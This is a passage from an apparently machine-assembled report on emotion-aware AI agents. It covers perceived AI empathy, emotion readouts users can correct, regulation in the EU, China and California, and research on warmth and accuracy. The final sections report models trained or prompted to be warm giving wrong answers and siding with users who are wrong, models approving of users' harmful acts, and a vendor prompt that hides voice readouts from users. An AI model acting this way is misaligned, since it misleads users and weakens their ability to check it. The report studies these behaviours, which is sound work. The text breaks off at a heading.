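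### When people know that an AI wrote the reply

Comparisons of AI and human empathy depend on who is judging. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, onlookers read answers that ChatGPT and physicians had given to questions on an online forum, and rated ChatGPT's as more empathic (3.25 against 2.60, d = 0.56). The researchers also told the onlookers who had written each answer, sometimes falsely. Answers scored higher when the onlookers believed a physician had written them, whoever the real author was. Both effects were large, and ChatGPT's answers scored highest when they were attributed to a physician.

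Physicians who answer strangers on a forum may write more curtly than they would speak to a patient, so their replies are fairly easy to outdo. But *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* found the same preference for AI over people with relevant expertise, again with onlookers as judges.

Studies of people who receive the replies matter more to a designer than studies of onlookers, who aren't the ones in trouble. *Third-party evaluators* describes a study in which people received replies from a human or an AI, with labels that were sometimes false. The AI's replies made them feel more heard, but believing that a reply came from an AI made them feel less heard. With accurate labels, the two effects cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by both. The paper also describes an experiment in which talking about emotions for 25 minutes helped people whether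 they thought the listener was a human or an AI, so the label doesn't always matter.

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 university students each spent about fifteen minutes exchanging written answers with a partner. The questions were designed to create closeness. The partner's answers came either from another student or from PaLM 2, a Google language model playing a fictional student. When the questions were personal and participants thought their partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students. When they thought their partner was an AI, they wrote less and the AI no longer had an advantage. They also felt less close, though some closeness still developed.

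Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to self-disclosure, because its answers revealed more about the supposed writer. The AI had made these details up. All the partners' answers were written before the exchange began, so no partner could respond to anything a participant wrote. People can evidently feel close to a partner who seems open, even when that partner isn't listening to them.

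Two further studies of recipients found that people respond more favourably when they believe a human is replying. The news report *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people who thought a chatbot was human told it more and felt better supported. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* summarises another, in which every reply came from an AI but people rated those labelled human as more empathetic. The more they suspected that an AI had edited a "human" reply, the lower they rated it. The paper's own finding, given in its title, is consistent with these results. People seem to value sympathy partly because another person took the trouble to offer it, and better wording can't supply that.

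### Giving evidence of understanding

Grounding is how people in a conversation check that they have understood each other. A nod or "uh huh" is weak evidence of understanding. Restating what the speaker meant is stronger evidence, because a listener who had missed the point couldn't do it. In *Empathic Grounding*, Arjmand, Nouraei and colleagues (2024) propose that when someone talks about something emotional, the listener also has to show that they understand the feeling.

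Researchers tested this with a robot head that interviewed people about a recent episode of pain. Eighteen people completed the experiment, and the team excluded one because of a technical error. A hidden researcher chose when the robot asked each question, but it reacted to the answers automatically. For nine people, GPT-3.5 received the transcript and the person's two most common facial expressions, and produced a short sympathetic remark with a matching facial expression for the robot. For the other eight, the robot kept a neutral face and said something like "Noted" or "OK".

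All nine people in the first group said the robot had listened, compared with three of the eight in the second. The first group also liked the robot more (5.78 against 3.63 out of 7), felt more strongly that they and the robot understood each other (4.78 against 3.13), and rated it higher for empathy (t(15) = 2.17, p < .05). They felt it cared about them more, too, but that difference was not significant (5.00 against 3.50, p = .20).

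With so few people, the size of these gaps is very uncertain. The comparison was also lopsided, like the one behind the preference for emotion-aware agents in virtual reality. The reply "Noted" shows no understanding of the facts either, so a robot that had only said "a week of back pain, worse at night" might have done nearly as well.

Reading users' facial expressions sometimes made the robot's replies odd. One person said with a smile that the weather was cloudy, and the robot answered, "I'm glad you find joy in it". Another smiled while confirming a painful experience, and the robot praised their honesty and strength. Without the facial data, GPT-3.5 would have said that it understood their pain. Arjmand and colleagues count such cases as successes, but people often smile out of politeness when they talk about pain.

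### What users notice within a conversation

In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 employees of a large technology company talked to a language model about their own concerns, from writing tasks to family conflicts. They held 695 text conversations over about four weeks. After each one, they rated every reply on seven aspects of empathy: whether the agent recognised their feelings, grasped their point of view and goals, responded suitably, showed a wish to help, showed interest, considered their circumstances, and remembered what they had said.

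When asked at the end which aspect mattered most, participants chose understanding their point of view and goals 54 times, ahead of responding suitably (37) and recognising their feelings (36). One said that a wrong answer delivered with emotion doesn't help. Ratings of the seven aspects rose and fell almost together (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.94), so they can't separate the aspects well. People seem to have formed one general verdict, which correlated with success at the task (r = 0.62). They thought empathy was relevant to only 46% of the replies.

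One participant, who was worried about several projects, received seven suggestions and said they were overwhelming. The agent apologised but sent three more, and the participant called its empathy superficial. Another asked for a short introduction to an email and got five paragraphs, then another five after complaining. A third, whose dog was behaving strangely, felt heard because the agent remembered that their walks had become shorter.

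Users rated a conversation 0.66 points lower for empathy, on a five-point scale, when they also rated at least one of its replies poor, after adjustment for the model, the topic and the user's characteristics. The effect is large (d = 1.14), but it doesn't prove that one poor reply lowers the rating of an otherwise good conversation. The same person gave both ratings within minutes, and a conversation that was already going badly would produce both a poor reply and a low score. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer (11.7 turns against 9.5), so there were more chances for one to occur. The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, are several generations old, and current ones probably give poor replies less often.

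Suh and colleagues also had GPT-4o read 672 of the conversations and predict the user's rating on a five-level scale. It was exactly right 48.7% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common level. Its predictions were usually within one level, which is easy because few ratings were low. Some users had wanted things they never mentioned, such as videos, so the transcripts could not have shown why they were disappointed. It is therefore better to ask users whether they feel understood than to infer it from transcripts.

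### Does displayed empathy mislead?

Critics, including Cuadra and colleagues (2024), object that machines' displays of empathy mislead people. When a friend says "I know how hard this is for you", the listener has reason to expect further help, such as a phone call the next day. The same sentence from a language model gives no such reason, so a user who relies on it may be wrong about what help will come as well as what the machine feels. Suh and colleagues warn that simulated empathy could mislead users in sensitive settings such as mental health support. Picard's slides present Laura's success but also list machines that "feel/care" under deception.

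The opposing view is that perceived empathy can help people even if the machine doesn't feel it. Stacchio and colleagues take a pragmatic position like this, citing Inzlicht and colleagues. They ask only how a language model can convey an empathic tone while being open about not being human, and don't claim that it has genuine empathy. The recipients who felt equally heard by humans and AI are good evidence for this view because the sources were accurately labeled.

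If social reactions are as automatic as Reeves and Nass thought, telling people at the top of the chat that they are talking to a machine won't prevent those reactions. Kleinert's results only partly support this view, because knowing about the AI reduced closeness but didn't remove it.

The two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of statement in mind. "You shouldn't have had to upload that twice" is true whoever says it, so a user who takes comfort from it isn't mistaken. "I felt awful when I saw your upload fail" is true only if the speaker has feelings. A designer can have the agent acknowledge the user's trouble without claiming to have feelings, though an honest agent can still harm a user who becomes too attached to it.

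### Principles for the reply

An agent should therefore claim no feelings and no shared experiences. This gives up some closeness, since invented self-disclosure is what brought people closer to Kleinert's AI. But users may find out that the disclosures are invented, and finding out late probably does more harm than being told early. In *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency*, people said they would empathise less with personal stories if an AI had written them, but they were less reluctant when they had known this before reading (d = 0.33 and 0.36). The study supports this point only indirectly, because it measured people's empathy for a narrator, not how well they felt understood.

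An agent can show understanding by naming the specifics of the user's problem. "Both uploads failed because of a size limit that the page doesn't show" is better than "I understand your frustration", which would fit any complaint, because it describes this user's problem and the user can check it. If the agent is unsure what the user wants, asking one short question is better than offering a list of suggestions.

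Consistency means keeping to what the user has already said, especially after a complaint. If someone says a reply was too long, the next one has to be short, and an apology followed by another long reply is worse than no apology. Consistency doesn't mean repeating the same sympathetic phrase, which annoyed Laura's users even though they liked her.

Within one conversation, users reasonably expect the agent to remember what they have told it. Between conversations, it should ask first, for example, "Shall I remember that you prefer to do this in the evening?" Bickmore and Picard imagined an agent that would tell a user's best friend about setbacks at work and arrange an outing, and noted that this raises the question of who may learn what. Users who let the agent remember something have not also agreed to let it tell others or bring the subject up at any time. A user who once said that the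 page about their divorce was hard to face may be glad if the agent leaves that page until last, but not if it opens the next conversation by asking about the divorce.

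## Telling users that their emotions are read, and letting them correct or refuse it

The user with the passport photo knows that the agent has the answers they typed, but may not know that it is also analysing their voice. How much the agent should tell them, and whether they can overrule its reading of their emotions, depends partly on what an emotion readout is, which HCI researchers have disputed for about twenty years.

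### Emotion as information or as interaction

Picard's approach treats emotion as information. The computer infers a person's emotional state from its signs, as in her hidden Markov model, and a more accurate estimate makes a better system. In *Affect: From Information to Interaction* (2005), Kirsten Boehner, Rogério DePaula, Paul Dourish and Phoebe Sengers criticised this approach for treating an emotion as a finished object inside one person, which a computer can detect and pass on like a message. They argued that people make and interpret emotions as they interact, drawing on their culture and the situation. A designer who accepts this will care more about whether users understand their own emotions than about whether the computer does.

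The two approaches explain the flat "Fine, I'll do it again" differently. If emotion is information, the user was either annoyed or not, and a recogniser that labels the user annoyed is right or wrong. If emotion takes shape in interaction, the user may have felt only a vague weariness, which a clumsy reply could turn into annoyance. Students reported frustration after Survey Sam expressed sympathy, which offers some support for the second account, though the message may only have made them more willing to admit what they already felt.

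The critique is also political, because whoever writes the list of labels decides which feelings the system can attribute to a user, and a hidden readout lets the system act on that attribution without the user's own account. Sengers, Boehner and others built alternatives, including Affector, which linked two colleagues' offices by video and distorted the picture according to rules the colleagues could set. It never named a mood, so they had to work out what the distortions meant.

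Defenders of detection can reasonably reply that an estimate can be useful without capturing everything about an emotion, just as a weather forecast can. Interpretation also takes effort, and a user who has just lost a form has little to spare. Two colleagues can use their shared history to make sense of a distorted picture, but an agent has no such history with a stranger. The hardest case for the interactional approach is a user in danger who plays down the danger, because a system that waits for that person to interpret their own feelings may wait too long.

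Each side can use the other's tools. An interactional system can use sensors, and Picard's imaginary piano teacher asked the pupil when the signs were ambiguous. The two sides disagree about whether the system or the user finally decides what the user is feeling. For most agents, it is sensible to let the recogniser make the first guess and the user overrule it. If there are signs of danger, however, the agent should ask again even if the user says that everything is fine.

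### A hidden readout and an editable one

When an agent doesn't show its guess about the user's emotion, the user hears only the effect, such as a shorter and more apologetic reply. If the guess is wrong, the user may notice that the agent is behaving oddly but has no way to find out why.

An editable readout would put a line like this beside the conversation:

`Your voice: possibly frustrated. [That's right] [No] [Stop using my voice]`

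Pressing "No" should change the readout for the current message and also make the agent trust the recogniser less for the rest of the conversation. The arithmetic for combining words and readouts shows why. In that example, the detector reported annoyance for 60% of annoyed users and 20% of the others. But suppose this user's ordinary voice is clipped and sets the detector off 60% of the time even when they are content. Then:

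odds after the report = odds before × (0.60 / 0.60)

The report no longer changes the odds. One "No" is weak evidence that the detector misreads this person, but three in a row are fairly strong evidence. If the agent forgets each correction, the user has to repeat it every turn.

Showing the readout also has drawbacks. Someone at the next desk can read it, and it can influence the user. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2017), Aaron Springer, Victoria Hollis and Steve Whittaker gave people a program that supposedly judged how positive or negative their emotional writing was. Its judgments were random, but people were still inclined to trust them. Leaving "possibly frustrated" unchanged therefore doesn't count as confirming it, and a company that trained its recogniser on uncorrected readouts would partly be training it on the recogniser's own suggestions.

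A permanent display is probably too much for a short task. The agent can instead explain the readout once, show it on request and keep the off switch easy to access.

### Applying the guidelines for human-AI interaction

Saleema Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft published eighteen general design rules in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), after 49 design practitioners had tested them on 20 existing products. Several of the rules apply directly to agents that read users' emotions.

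Two of them call for designers to make clear what a system can do and how well. Before the first spoken turn, an agent could say, "I use your tone of voice to guess when to slow down. I often guess wrong." This is more useful than a percentage. A user who read that the winner of the 2025 speech competition was "43% accurate" would not know that there were eight classes, or that the figure measured agreement with listeners.

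Other guidelines call for efficient dismissal and efficient correction. Users should be able to get rid of an unwanted response, for instance by saying "just answer the question", and to change the emotion readout behind it. An agent that offers only dismissal may drop its sympathetic remark but go on treating the user as upset. Under the guidelines, users should also be able to find out why the system acted as it did and have global controls, which here would include a setting that turns emotion reading off for good.

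Hume's published sample prompt does poorly by these standards. Because it tells the language model not to mention the voice expressions, users learn about them only if the developer's own interface explains them. The prompt also omits how often the expressions are wrong. A user could say "I'm not anxious", and the model would see those words, but the next message could still arrive with "very anxious" attached. The instruction not to mention the expressions is most troubling when a user asks, "Why are you talking to me like that?", because an honest answer would have to mention them.

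The instruction has a reasonable motive, since an agent that recited three emotions after every sentence would be unbearable. A better instruction would prevent this while still letting the agent admit to the readout: "Don't bring up the expressions unprompted. If the user asks, explain that you receive guesses based on their voice, and accept any correction." According to Hume's guide, users can change the agent's delivery during a conversation by saying, for example, "speak faster". A spoken command such as "stop reading my tone" could work the same way, provided it stops the software from sending the expressions to the model and doesn't merely ask the model to ignore them.

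Empathic Prompting does slightly better on correction, because it gently asks about a mismatch and so lets the user disagree. But the system adds facial readings to the prompt automatically, and it keeps adding them whatever the user answers. Stacchio and colleagues see this as an advantage, because users don't have to operate anything. That is a fair reason not to make people adjust emotional settings while they talk about something painful, but it doesn't count for much against a notice at the start and an off switch, which require nothing during the conversation. The readout would also be easy to show to users, because it is already a line of text.

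### Wording a guess so that the user can correct it

When an agent says "You are angry", it makes a claim about the user's feelings, which the user knows better than the agent does. To correct it, the user has to argue about themselves, and "No, I'm not!" tends to sound angry. "You sound angry" is more accurate because it describes the user's expression, but it still draws attention to their behaviour.

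"This sounds frustrating" describes the situation, so the user doesn't need to correct it even if they are calm. "Shall I slow down?" doesn't mention emotion, and the user can accept or refuse the offer in one word. It is the best choice when the agent has to decide what to do, though it can seem evasive to someone who has just described a bereavement.

Research on conversations between people gives some support for naming emotions. In *Emotional Acknowledgment* (2021), Alisa Yu, Justin Berg and Julian Zlatev found across six studies that people trusted someone more when that person acknowledged their emotion, for example by saying "You seem upset". The effect was stronger for negative emotions. People even trusted someone who mistook their positive emotion for a negative one more than someone who said nothing about it, but the opposite mistake did not increase trust. An agent that wrongly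 says "You seem upset" may therefore do less harm than one that wrongly says "You seem happy".

However, Yu and colleagues explain their result by the effort that naming an emotion can lead to. Someone who remarks that a colleague seems upset may have to spend the next half hour listening, so the remark is a sign of willingness to help. An agent doesn't take on that effort, so users may give it less credit for naming an emotion. They may also wonder how it knew.

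The studies of machines suggest that naming an emotion is safer when the user confirms it. Klein's agent named frustration only after players had reported it, and let them correct it, while drivers in BMW's study ranked the interface that displayed their mood lowest. These designs differed in much more than wording, so they can't show which wording is best. A cautious designer would have the agent name an emotion when the user has already named it, talk about the situation when the evidence is indirect, and ask about the next step when its only evidence is the emotion readout.

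### The European Union restricts reading emotion from the body

The EU's AI Act regulates emotion reading according to the data it uses. Article 3(39), as set out in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Such data come from the technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as the face, and don't have to be good enough to identify the person. The definition covers a voice recogniser that outputs "frustrated" but not a program that finds frustration in the wording of a typed message.

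Typing style counts as biometric data, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 25*, so inferring irritation from how hard and fast someone types is emotion recognition, while inferring it from the words they type isn't. Pain and fatigue are physical states, so detecting them falls outside the definition, as does detecting a smile or a raised voice without inferring an emotion from it. An agent that slows down because the user speaks slowly would therefore seem to be outside the definition, and one that slows down because it has classified the user as sad would be inside. Renaming the output doesn't change whether a system is covered, since the Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems, as Hogan Lovells reports, treats an "angry attitude" as an angry emotion.

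Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and educational institutions. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, and it covers recruitment and admissions. If the lost form is a job application, the employer may not infer emotion from the applicant's voice, even to make the agent kinder. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a call centre may not track its employees' emotions, though the ban doesn't stop it from tracking its customers'. CMS also lists an online language course as outside the ban, but the Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban can reach online and distance learning, so a course provider would be unwise to rely on the more lenient reading.

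The ban has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve certified medical devices, and general monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify. So an employer can't give staff a wellbeing agent that infers burnout from their voices. The ban would not stop an agent that inferred burnout from their typed messages, although other laws might.

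That result is hard to reconcile with one reason for the ban, the power that employers and schools hold over people, because an employee has as much to fear from a readout based on text. It fits better with the other reason, the technology's shortcomings. The Act's recital 44 lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, which are close to the standards that Barrett and colleagues applied to facial expressions. Reading emotion from text also produces errors, but it did better than reading it from the face in the robot study by Dragut and colleagues.

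Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. An amending regulation, which Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* dates to 24 July 2026, postponed those duties. They will apply to stand-alone systems, including biometric ones, from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

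The duty to inform, in Article 50(3), has applied since 2 August 2026. It falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so a company that buys a voice recogniser from a supplier has to tell its own users. In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) explains that people must have the information by their first interaction or exposure. It gives the example of a pop-up that tells players, before a computer game starts, that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. The duty also covers recordings that a company analyses later. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

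According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, deployers must tell people that the system is operating, but the article doesn't require them to explain its purpose. It also doesn't require them to say how reliable the system is or provide a way to correct the result. "We analyse your voice for emotion" might satisfy Article 50(3) but would fail most of Amershi and colleagues' guidelines.

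Telling users that a system reads their emotions isn't enough to make it lawful, because it must also comply with data protection law. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several data protection rules by analysing emotions in the voices of customers and employees, and told the bank to stop.

Designers who want guidance that also covers text can use IEEE 7014-2024, a voluntary standard on the ethics of "emulated empathy" from the engineers' association IEEE. It applies to systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotional states, whatever data they use.

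### China requires companion services to notice distress

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction, in force since 15 July 2026, define their scope by the type of service rather than the type of data. They cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China, whether through text, images, audio or video (City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the final text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction.

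That condition leaves some doubt about whether the rules cover emotion-responsive agents. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed while the rules were still a draft. An exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: emotion recognition is switched on, its results affect the output, and the model has a structured empathetic style. The agent with the lost form would meet the first two. It is probably exempt under the final text, because helping someone finish a form is customer service and the emotional interaction doesn't continue. A support agent that checks in on the same user every evening might not be exempt.

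Under Article 13, a provider that finds a user in extreme emotional turmoil must promptly generate content that calms them and encourages them to seek help. If a user clearly shows that they are in a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, or is suffering a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact, whose details it collects at registration.

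The December 2025 draft told providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. The final Measures drop that sentence but have much the same effect, because a provider must notice that a user is distressed before it can calm them, and Article 23 makes identifying users in extreme states part of the official safety assessment. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) summarises the rules as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

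The Measures don't specify a method or an acceptable error rate. This matters because most alarms can be false when distress is rare. An unnecessary calming message does little harm, but an unnecessary call to a user's mother may do a lot. The requirement that the danger be clear offers some protection against such calls. The draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum's objection that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. The final text drops the takeover requirement, but a surprised relative on the phone could also make things worse.

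Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and to remind them prominently if they show signs of excessive dependence. Providers must also remind users of the time whenever they use the service for more than two hours without a break. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the time reminder among the measures for dependent users, but in the translated text it applies to everyone. When a user asks to leave by a button, voice command or keyword, Article 19 requires the service to stop promptly and not continue the conversation to keep them there.

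Users can copy and delete their chat history, and providers need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information. But the Measures give users no right to refuse the monitoring itself. In an interview for Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance calls the balance between users' autonomy and necessary protection a key question that regulators will have to keep addressing in practice.

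### California relies on disclosure and lawsuits

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that only provide customer service. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is an AI.

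Operators must also have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which must include referring users who express them to a crisis service. A system has to recognise such statements to follow the protocol, but the law doesn't require it to read emotion more widely. Singer and Sheehan mention a reminder after three hours of continuous use. The law requires this only for users the operator knows are minors, so it is narrower than China's two-hour rule. People harmed by a violation can sue, whereas China leaves enforcement to its regulators.

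### One regime restricts what another requires

| | EU AI Act | China's Interim Measures | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | Inferring emotion from biometric data | Continuing emotional interaction | A chatbot that can sustain a relationship |
| Emotion read from text | Outside the emotion rules | Covered | Covered where it concerns suicide or self-harm |
| Reading emotion | Banned at work and in education, high-risk elsewhere | Needed in order to respond to distress | Needed only to recognise suicidal thoughts or self-harm |
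| What users must be told | That emotion recognition is in use | That it is an AI, and the time after every two hours | That it is an AI, if they could be misled; minors also get a reminder every three hours |
| Maximum penalty or remedy | €15 million or 3% of turnover for failing to inform | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and suspension of the service | Damages in private lawsuits |

In writing their rules, European legislators worried mainly that a system reading people's emotions would get them wrong or use them against people, while Chinese regulators worried that a system would talk to someone in despair without noticing.

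In practice, the EU and Chinese rules conflict less than this suggests. The EU's outright ban covers work and education, and China's Measures largely exclude work assistants and educational services. For companion apps, a company could look for distress in the text of the conversation, which would count towards its Chinese duties and fall outside the EU's definition of emotion recognition. This method would miss users whose distress shows only in their voices. In Europe, the company could also detect emotion from voice if it gave notice, complied with data protection law and prepared for the high-risk duties of 2027.

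The EU's notice duty, China's Measures and SB 243 all leave out a simple way for users to say that the readout is wrong or to keep using the service without it, but designers can provide both. A user who turns off voice reading should still get the form restored, the photo attached and an apology for the failed uploads. Users don't have much of a choice if refusing makes the service noticeably worse. A companion service in China would still have to act on what a user plainly writes about suicide, and designers should state this beside the switch on the settings page.

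## What warmth does to accuracy and honesty

The user with the lost form may be happy for the agent to read the emotion in their voice, but they still need the truth about the deadline. Research from 2026 suggests that making a language model sound warmer can make it less accurate and more likely to agree with people who are wrong. Researchers disagree about how much of this harm comes from the warmth itself.

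### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported the main experiment in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style. They told GPT-4o to keep every factual detail while validating the user's feelings, offering reassurance and writing as if to a trusted friend. The preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes these instructions.

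The team then fine-tuned five models on the new replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. The original and warm versions gave free-text answers to the same questions, which covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). GPT-4o graded the answers, and the team checked a sample of its grades against human grades.

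The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a public summary under the same title, gives the example of the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models correctly call this a hoax, but a warm model might answer that it is fascinating how coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the task. Training them to be warmer raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The rise was largest for medicine (8.6 points) and misconceptions (8.4), and smaller for conspiracy theories (5.4) and general knowledge (4.9).

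Ibrahim and colleagues also added sentences to the questions, such as a remark about feeling down or a wrong guess at the answer. These changed the gap between the warm and original models:

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| Deference to the model | 5.24 |
| An emotion (average of sadness, anger and happiness) | 8.87 |
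| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these figures. The figures here are averages over all five models and all four tasks, and none exceeds 12.1. Most of the abstract's range must therefore describe particular combinations of model, task and message. A designer can expect closer to 7 points for an ordinary question and treat 30 as a bad case.

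Anger and happiness made no reliable difference to the gap, but sadness widened it by 60%. This could matter for any agent that passes the label "sad" to its model. Ibrahim and colleagues expressed the sadness in the user's own words, so their results don't show whether a label has the same effect. A team that uses labels should test for it.

### Whether warmth is the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so the team ran several checks. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect of warmth from 7.43 points to 6.99.

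In the most informative check, the team fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If the conversations or the training procedure had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have shown a similar increase.

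Three of the models also received the warmth instructions as a system prompt, without any training. Accuracy often fell, though less than after training and not in every test. But when the user stated a false belief, it fell by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. A designer who only writes "be warm and caring" in a prompt may therefore have the same problem.

In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and also trained models on the original replies, with no change of tone, a control that Ibrahim's team had not used. This lowered accuracy about as much as warm training did. Averaged over three small models and the three question sets that both studies used (TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA),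 accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and by 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to the mismatch between long, casual training conversations and short factual tests.

Both teams may be right, because they tested different things. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, in which a model cannot soften a correction. Ibrahim's warm models also did well on standard tests with fixed answers, and made their extra errors in open-ended replies. But cold training is an imperfect control. Direct, concise examples may improve accuracy enough to hide some damage from the training, and Ibrahim's team had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate than the warm one.

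Shi and colleagues' next experiment partly supports the original worry. They had GPT-4o write two sets of replies to the same 4,803 prompts, one warm throughout and the other with a tone matched to the subject: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm with users who wanted agreement, and warm for emotional support. Models trained on the two sets hardly differed in factual accuracy. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the uniformly warm models scored 15, 29 and 7 points lower than the others. The test used only 125 questions, so the smallest gap could be chance. The larger two suggest that constant warmth affects a model's honesty under pressure more than its factual accuracy.

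Ibrahim and colleagues name other limits. Real products may use more careful training than theirs, and messages that combine a personal disclosure, an emotion and a factual question may be rare. They add that companion apps may train on much more intimate conversations than their study did, which could make the effect worse. All five of the study's models date from 2024, and Shi's main experiments used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

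### Newer models asked to be kinder

In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They studied receptiveness, which means showing that you have considered another person's view while remaining free to disagree. Their material came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong.

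Each model judged every quarrel twice, once as the user told it and once in a neutral third-person version. The team then computed a score for deference:

Syc = P(more) + ½ P(same)

P(more) is the share of quarrels in which the model blamed the user more in the neutral version, and P(same) is the share in which its verdict didn't change. A model that favours the user as often as it disfavours them scores 0.5. The balance between the two is

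P(more) − P(less) = 2 × Syc − 1

Without special instructions, Claude scored 0.47 and Gemini 0.49, so neither favoured the user. When the team described receptiveness and told the models to show more of it, Claude rose to 0.56 and Gemini to 0.54. Claude's balance, the share of quarrels in which it favoured the user minus the share in which it disfavoured them, went from −0.06 to 0.12, although nobody had asked it to change its verdicts.

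This effect is smaller than Ibrahim's, but it shows that asking a current model for a kinder manner can still change the substance of its answer. It concerns blame in a quarrel, where reasonable people differ, and doesn't show what happens to medical facts.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined how sycophantic answers affect people. They first measured how often eleven models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, approved of what a user had done or planned to do. The models approved 49% more often than people did.

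That figure appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people approved 39% of the time, and the models' approval rate was 48 points higher. On Reddit posts where the community had ruled against the poster, the models approved 51% of the time, while the human rate was zero by design. In one case The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it was all right to leave their rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human answer said visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

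Some of those approvals may be fair. In Isley's experiment, 27% of participants' judgments sided with the poster even though both the top Reddit comment and the model had blamed them. The models also approved of 47% of statements describing harmful acts, including lies and forgery, which are much harder to excuse.

In three further experiments with 2,405 people, some received replies that endorsed what they had done and others replies that disapproved. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. Those who talked to the flattering model felt about 25% more in the right afterwards and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when people only imagined being in a conflict. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 75% of those who received disapproving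 replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received flattering ones.

People nevertheless preferred the flattering AI. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to want to use it again. Some called it objective or honest. A company relying on satisfaction scores would therefore have wrongly favored flattery.

One experiment also varied the style of the reply, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style had no significant effect on how right people felt or on whether they wanted to make amends. A designer therefore can't make a flattering agent harmless by making its tone more neutral. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a reply that took neither side, because people tended to read such replies as approval, so their results show the gap between flattery and disapproval but not how much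 of it comes from each.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

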